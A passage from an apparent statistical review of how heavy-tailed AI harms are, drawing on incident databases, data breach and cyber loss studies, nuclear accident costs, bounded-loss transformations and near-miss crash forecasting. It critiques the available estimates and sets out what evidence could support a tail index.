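Dividing one event's loss among several records turns a tail with an infinite mean into one with a finite mean, although the event is the same. Removing duplicates does not settle which version is right, because the boundaries of an incident are partly a matter of choice. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could record the scandal as one incident with an enormous harm, or as a separate incident with a smaller harm for each family.

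Articles about a general pattern, rather than a single incident, can also make harm totals hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms in each matching entry of the AI Incident Database. For chatbots and self-harm, the estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost all of the rise comes from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

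An entry that summarises many conversations does not belong in a list of single incidents. The 2025 search found 12 matching entries. If an analyst used the harm counts as severities, with a threshold of 1, a single entry with a count of 10,000 would add log(10,000)/12, or 0.77, to the Hill estimate, which is enough by itself to imply infinite variance.

### Missing exposure counts

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a harm could have happened, such as miles driven or conversations held. The Hill estimator can be computed without it, but it is needed to forecast how many failures will exceed a level x. That expected number is the exposure times the failure rate times S(x), the probability that a failure exceeds x. Incident records provide neither the exposure nor the failure rate.

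Without exposure counts, people can easily mistake wider use of AI for more dangerous AI. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60% to 33%. These figures are rough because they extend OpenAI's data on its own users to every chatbot.

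Greater use also produces larger record losses. For a power-law tail with index α, multiplying the number of failures by m multiplies the typical largest loss by m^(1/α). If use triples while the failure rate and the tail stay the same, the typical largest loss about doubles when α = 1.5 and rises by about 55% when α = 2.5. A new record loss is therefore weak evidence that the tail has become heavier.

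AI use also spreads to new activities as it grows. If failures in banking have a heavier tail than failures in customer service, the estimated α will fall as banking failures make up more of the record, even if neither activity has become riskier. Separating a change in the mix of activities from a change in risk requires exposure counts for each activity.

### Disputed causation

Suppose hackers steal $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange after months of preparation. One step is to hijack an AI tool belonging to the exchange, but the other steps need no AI.

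An editor could reasonably include such a theft in a record of AI incidents because an AI system was involved, or leave it out because the thieves might have succeeded without one.

This decision can determine the tail estimate. Suppose an analyst has 20 losses above a threshold of $6 million, including the theft, and the other 19 alone would give ξ = 0.4. The theft is 1,000 times the threshold, so it contributes log(1,000)/20, or about 0.35, to ξ. The table shows the estimate of ξ if the analyst attributes all, some or none of the theft to AI.

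| Share attributed to AI | Multiple of the threshold | Contribution to ξ | ξ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| None (theft left out) | – | – | 0.40 | 2.5 |

The variance is clearly finite in the last row and infinite in the first two. The usual standard error is 0.16 in the first row and 0.09 in the last. It reflects random variation in a sample of losses, but not doubt about whether one of the losses belongs in the sample.

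The theft also fits badly with the other 19 losses. If α were 2.5, the chance that any of 20 exceedances would reach 1,000 times the threshold would be less than one in a million. Either the tail is much heavier than the other losses suggest, or the theft comes from a different population, such as large thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges. In the second case, including the theft mixes the tail of exchange thefts, which would exist without AI, into the estimate.

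More investigation will not always resolve such cases. Paeth and colleagues note that establishing causation requires knowing what would have happened without the AI system, which may be impossible. Even the companies involved may lack the necessary logs, so compulsory reporting would not fully solve the problem. An analyst can at least publish the estimate with and without each disputed case.

Filling gaps in incident reports with assumptions can bias a tail estimate. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, one report described a chatbot that persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they assumed that this was the wrong decision. Assuming the worst suits their aim of cataloguing the kinds of harm that AI can cause, but in a tail estimate it would replace unknown severities with high ones.

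### What the records can support

Incident records are much better evidence that a kind of harm exists than of how its severity is distributed. One confirmed case shows that the harm is possible, and its details may show how it came about. Mengesha and colleagues also use the records to set a lower bound on the number of harms, since there must be at least as many as there are genuine, distinct cases on record. Similarly, the largest confirmed loss is a lower bound on the largest possible loss.

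An incident record could support a tail estimate if it included every loss above a fixed level, such as $1 million, because extreme value methods use only losses above a threshold. The record would need a consistent rule for what counts as one event, and each entry would need a measured loss and a note on how much AI contributed. With counts of how often AI systems are used, the record could also support forecasts.

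Existing laws require some AI incidents to be reported, but they do not make the data public. Under the EU AI Act, companies must report serious incidents with high-risk systems to national authorities, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report theirs to the EU AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a handful of frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires public disclosure.

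## Inferring AI harm tails from other losses or from theory

Incident records do not measure the size of AI harms, so some researchers infer the distribution of these harms from measured losses of other kinds. They usually argue that AI harms are heavy-tailed because they arise in similar ways to losses from data breaches, cyberattacks and industrial accidents, which are heavy-tailed. This argument fails if those losses are less well understood than people assume, or if AI harms lack whatever makes those losses heavy-tailed.

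Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, turns the argument into a procedure. In the paper's example, a warehouse replaces conventional picking machines with AI-driven robots. Perrier starts from the known distribution of picking times for the conventional machines, then assumes that a small share ε of the robots' times comes from a GPD with ξ above 0. Experts choose ε and ξ, and analysts revise both as data arrive.

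This procedure assumes a heavy tail, because any ε above zero gives the whole mixture the experts' ξ. The forecast is therefore only as reliable as the comparison behind it until the warehouse has enough data to revise ξ, which can take a long time. If ε is 0.1%, the warehouse needs about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one extreme task, and about 96,000 to collect the 96 extreme tasks needed to estimate ξ to within 20% under ideal conditions.

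### Data breaches

Data breaches are the best-measured comparison, because companies often have to disclose how many personal records they lost. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. They found a power-law tail above 70,000 records with α = 0.7 ± 0.1, which implies an infinite mean. They showed that a stretched exponential was unnecessary above that level, but did not test a lognormal.

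Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US breaches of all sizes. Only the lognormal, which has a finite mean, passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test (p = 0.21). They say Maillart and Sornette's power law is indistinguishable from the tail of the lognormal they fitted. However, a fit to all breaches depends mostly on the ordinary ones, and they acknowledge that their fit deviates from the data for breaches of more than a million records.

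Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, fitted a power law with an upper limit on breach size to 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records. They estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, and that the limit was then about 200 million records. They expected the limit to grow by half within five years.

One breach contradicted that limit. In 2017, Yahoo disclosed that a 2013 attack had affected all of its nearly 3 billion accounts. The table gives each model's probability that a US breach at least that large would become public in the three years from September 2015.

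| Model | Chance |
|---|---|
| Power law with an upper limit of 200 to 300 million records | 0 |
| Lognormal | under 1% |
| Power law with α = 0.7 and no limit | about 7% |

The lognormal figure extends the three-year forecasts published by Edwards and colleagues, which were 25.7% for a breach of 80 million records and 16.2% for one of 130 million. The last row assumes 50 US breaches a year above 50,000 records, roughly the historical rate. The comparison shows the danger of estimating a limit from the data, but it does not establish a power law, because picking the largest breach on record after the fact favours the heaviest tail. The Yahoo attack had happened but was not yet public when Wheatley and colleagues published their estimate.

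Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, examined 167 hacks since 2014 that each exposed more than 25,000 records. A plain power law gave α = 0.35, but a truncated power law and a lognormal both fit better. The researchers could not distinguish between those two, so the shape of the tail remained uncertain.

### From records to money

The number of records breached does not measure harm, and converting it to money changes the tail. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite one estimate that the cost of a breach grows as the number of records to the power 0.76, and another, from data with larger breaches, that the power is 0.3. If records have α = 0.43, costs have an α of about 0.57 and an infinite mean under the first estimate, but an α of about 1.4 and a finite mean under the second.

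*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) estimates both kinds of tail from three databases. The table shows some of its Hill estimates, converted to α.

| Losses | Exceedances | α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records, malicious breaches (Privacy Rights Clearinghouse) | 572 | 0.43 | 0.39 to 0.46 |
| Money, malicious cyber incidents (Advisen) | 87 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.02 |
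| Money, malicious cyber incidents (SAS) | 67 | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.07 |
| Money, negligent cyber incidents (SAS) | 43 | 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.46 |
| Money, other negligent business losses (SAS) | 353 | 1.13 | 1.01 to 1.25 |
| The same losses with a lower threshold | 1,179 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases. This table supports that conclusion only weakly for financial losses. All three intervals for cyber losses include 1, and the last two rows give opposite results on whether the mean of the same losses is finite, because they use different thresholds. Only 5,789 of the 111,253 Advisen incidents have a known financial loss. Eling and colleagues also mention a study in which a gamma distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, fit cyber losses better than the alternatives.

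The SAS database covers publicly reported business losses of every kind. Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk*, identified 994 cyber incidents among the database's 22,075 losses. In *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (2019), they used peaks over threshold to separate everyday cyber losses from extreme ones. By then, the database held 1,579 breach-related losses above $100,000, with a median of $1.5 million and a mean of $43 million. A lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of 2.6 has the same ratio of mean to median, so this gap does not by itself show that the mean is infinite.

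In the most recent study, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims and a language model to find more than 150 events from 2020 to 2024 that each hit at least two insured organisations. They measured size by the number of victims, weighted to adjust for yearly differences in the number of claims. The density exponent was 1.74, so α was 0.74, and the power law passed its goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.52). The lognormal fitted slightly better on average, but not significantly, and they kept the power law because they wanted a worst-case bound.

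From this fit, Henderson and colleagues forecast an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, about once in 206 years. That estimate had a standard deviation of 621 years across resampled data sets. They put the loss at $200 billion, assuming that cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. The fit also implies an event ten times the size of MOVEit about once in 28 years, but losses that large have occurred far more often. A separate list of cyber catastrophes has nine losses of at least ten times MOVEit's $1 billion since 1998. Henderson and colleagues note that most of the historical losses came before 2005 and that victim counts are only loosely related to costs.

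### Nuclear accidents

Physical accidents can have equally heavy tails. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiled data on 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each, counting every death as $6 million. For the 59 accidents after 1980 that cost more than $20 million, α was about 0.55, and it stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as the threshold was raised to $1 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

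Accident costs before 1980 had an exponential tail, although the median cost among accidents above $20 million was higher, at $283 million compared with $77 million later. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 prevented many moderate accidents but not the worst ones, and that operators began to report more small accidents. An analyst who used nuclear accidents to choose a tail in 1979 would therefore have chosen a much lighter one than an analyst today.

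The largest accidents may not follow the fitted power law. The four largest radiation releases form a cluster far above it, and a model with a separate group for them fits significantly better (p = 0.04). The researchers call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that accidents beyond a certain size escape control. The evidence is weaker for costs, with p-values around 0.1. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) also concludes that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, but notes that its tests lose power when they cover the 20 largest. If dragon kings exist, a tail fitted to smaller accidents will underestimate the worst ones.

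With α = 0.55, the mean cost is infinite, but no real accident can have an infinite cost. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an expected loss of about $1.5 billion a year when they capped the cost of an accident at that of Fukushima, and $5.5 billion a year when they made the cap ten times higher.

### Losses with a physical limit

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb addressed this problem in a 2016 paper on deaths in war. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, but deaths in past wars are so far below that limit that their tail looks like a power law with an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb take the limit H from outside the data, in this case the world population, and stretch the scale so that H moves to infinity. For losses y above a lower level L, the stretched loss is

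z = L − H · log[(H − y)/(H − L)]

Losses far below H barely change. If H is $1 trillion, a loss of $1 billion stays at about $1 billion, but a loss of $900 billion becomes about $2.3 trillion. The stretched losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a GPD to them. Converting the fitted distribution back to the original scale gives a finite mean, even when the fitted ξ is above 1.

Suppose the stretched losses follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million with α = 0.8. The table shows how the mean depends on the limit.

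| Upper limit | Mean loss |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $42 million |
| $1 trillion | $69 million |
| $10 trillion | $111 million |

A typical sample of 100 such losses averages only about $15 million, because it rarely contains a loss near the limit. Cirillo and Taleb likewise found that the mean number of deaths in large wars was considerably higher than the historical average.

For AI harms, this method gives a finite number instead of the meaningless answer "infinite", but it still requires a measured α and a defensible limit. The Yahoo breach shows why the limit should be based on physical facts, such as the number of accounts that exist, rather than on the largest losses so far.

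### Predicting crashes from near misses

Road safety researchers can check their extrapolations against police crash counts. At a junction, they measure the time between one vehicle leaving a point and another on a crossing path reaching it. A gap of zero means a collision. They flip the sign of the gaps, fit an extreme value distribution to the shortest ones, and calculate the chance of a gap reaching zero.

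Suppose cameras record 20 gaps under two seconds in eight hours, and a GPD fit gives σ = 0.3 and ξ = −0.1. The chance that such a gap reaches zero is (1 − 0.1 · 2/0.3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000. If traffic is similar around the clock, the forecast is 0.4 crashes a year. With ξ = −0.05 it is 6.6, and with ξ = −0.15 it is zero. The standard error of ξ from 20 gaps is about 0.2, so eight hours of video is too little to distinguish between these forecasts.

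Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested this approach on right-angle collisions at signalised junctions in 2006. They found a promising relationship between their estimates and past crash counts, but eight hours of observation left wide intervals around the estimates. Based on simulations, they estimated that three to six weeks of observation would be about as precise as four years of crash records.

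The same method could apply to automated vehicles, whose sensors record every close encounter, but only if crashes develop out of close encounters. A car that brakes late will have many near misses before it crashes, but a car that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian may have few. The method also forecasts how often crashes happen, not how much harm each causes, so it cannot estimate the tail of the severity distribution.

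Near misses can reveal dangers that loss records omit. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette give the example of the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant, which was also hit by the 2011 tsunami but happened to keep one external power line. They recommend recording cyber near misses too, such as exposed data that nobody stole.

### Whether the cause carries over to AI

A resemblance is more convincing when it extends to the cause of the heavy tail. Maillart and Sornette trace the tail of data breaches to the sizes of organisations, which follow a power law with α of about 1. The largest breaches grow as the number of employees to the power 1.3. By the power rule, breach sizes should have α of about 1/1.3, or 0.77, close to the 0.7 they measured. This explanation is uncertain, because Edwards and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of a university and the size of its breaches.

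AI could have a similar mechanism if many people depend on the same model. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted many of its customers at once, and a faulty update to a widely used model could do the same. The harm would then depend on how many users the model has, and a few models have far more users than the rest. The comparison with breaches fits less well when a failure is isolated, such as a chatbot giving one person bad medical advice, because the number of other users has no effect on that person's injury.

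The choice of comparisons also introduces selection bias. Researchers study the tails of breaches and nuclear accidents because these have already caused enormous losses, so a list of well-studied comparisons will contain more heavy tails than a random list of technologies would.

### Deriving a heavy tail from a threshold

A different approach is to derive the tail from a model of how AI systems fail. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump suddenly when conditions change slightly. The model assumes that:

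- A single number x describes the state of the system, and x is near zero when the system is safe.
- A control parameter c varies at random and has some chance of falling on either side of a critical value c*.
- Below c*, the system returns to its safe state and causes no loss.
- Above c*, x jumps to a large value, and the loss increases with x.

The control parameter c could be computing power or the intensity of attacks, but Perrier calls its exact meaning "an open matter of debate". In the main theorem, the chance of a loss above y equals the chance that c exceeds the threshold c* by at least some margin, which shrinks to zero as y grows. Perrier concludes that limiting the chance of crossing the threshold limits the chance of an extreme loss, and that the tail resembles a Pareto distribution if the jump follows a power law near the threshold.

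The proof assumes that x becomes infinite as c approaches c* from above. The largest losses then occur just past the threshold, so a loss above y requires c to exceed c* by less than the margin, and the theorem's inequality is backwards. The corrected version does produce a power law, just as harm does when it grows without limit while a bounded score approaches its maximum. If the loss is proportional to d^(−r), where d is the distance past the threshold, and c has a positive density there, then α = 1/r. The heavy tail follows directly from assuming that losses grow without limit near the threshold.

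Perrier's example does not satisfy this assumption. Its state grows from zero like √d, so the largest losses happen far beyond the threshold, and their tail depends on how far c can go past it. The example also has no stable state below the threshold, where the model requires a safe one. The table shows the possible results when the loss is proportional to x², and therefore to d in this example.

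| Loss | Distribution of d | Tail of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional to d | Has an upper limit | Has an upper limit |
| Proportional to d | Exponential | Exponential, ξ = 0 |
| Proportional to d | Power law with index a | Power law with α = a |
| Proportional to 1/d | Any with positive density at zero | Power law with α = 1 |

The model therefore allows every kind of tail. In all four rows, though, if losses happen only after a crossing, the chance of a large loss cannot exceed the chance of a crossing, so keeping c well below c* reduces the risk.

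Perrier presents no data. To test the model, researchers would need a system they can safely push past its threshold many times, such as a group of AI agents in a sealed simulation under attacks of varying intensity. They would record c and the loss in each run, check for a sudden jump, and plot the log of the loss against the log of d. A downward slope near the threshold would support the version of the model that produces a power law by itself. An upward slope would mean that the tail depends on the distribution of c, which they would have to measure in real use.

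### Who has to prove what

Taleb is the best-known advocate of presuming that tails are heavy until someone shows otherwise. The main argument is that one enormous loss can rule out a thin tail, but no run of small losses can rule out a heavy one, because the largest losses may not have happened yet. Underestimating the tail is also the worse mistake for an insurer, since it may lead to bankruptcy, while overestimating it means holding too much capital. Henderson and colleagues' choice of a power law over an equally plausible lognormal follows this reasoning.

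Others object to asserting a tail index that nobody has measured. Presuming heavy tails does not determine α, and estimates for breaches, cyber losses and nuclear accidents range from about 0.35 to 1.1. Choosing a value below 1 also rules out comparing policies by expected loss, because the expected loss stays infinite even if a safeguard prevents 99% of failures. If no run of small losses can refute the presumption, its advocates should say in advance what evidence would refute it.

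*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls direct estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable". It describes using limits on acceptable risk indirectly, to help developers decide which model capabilities require stronger safety measures.

The presumption is easiest to justify when someone has to prepare for losses before the data exist. A regulator could reasonably require an AI company to survive the losses that α = 0.8 implies, up to a stated limit, and also publish the result for a lognormal. But the regulator could not justifiably report that AI harms have a tail index of 0.8, because that number comes from other industries.
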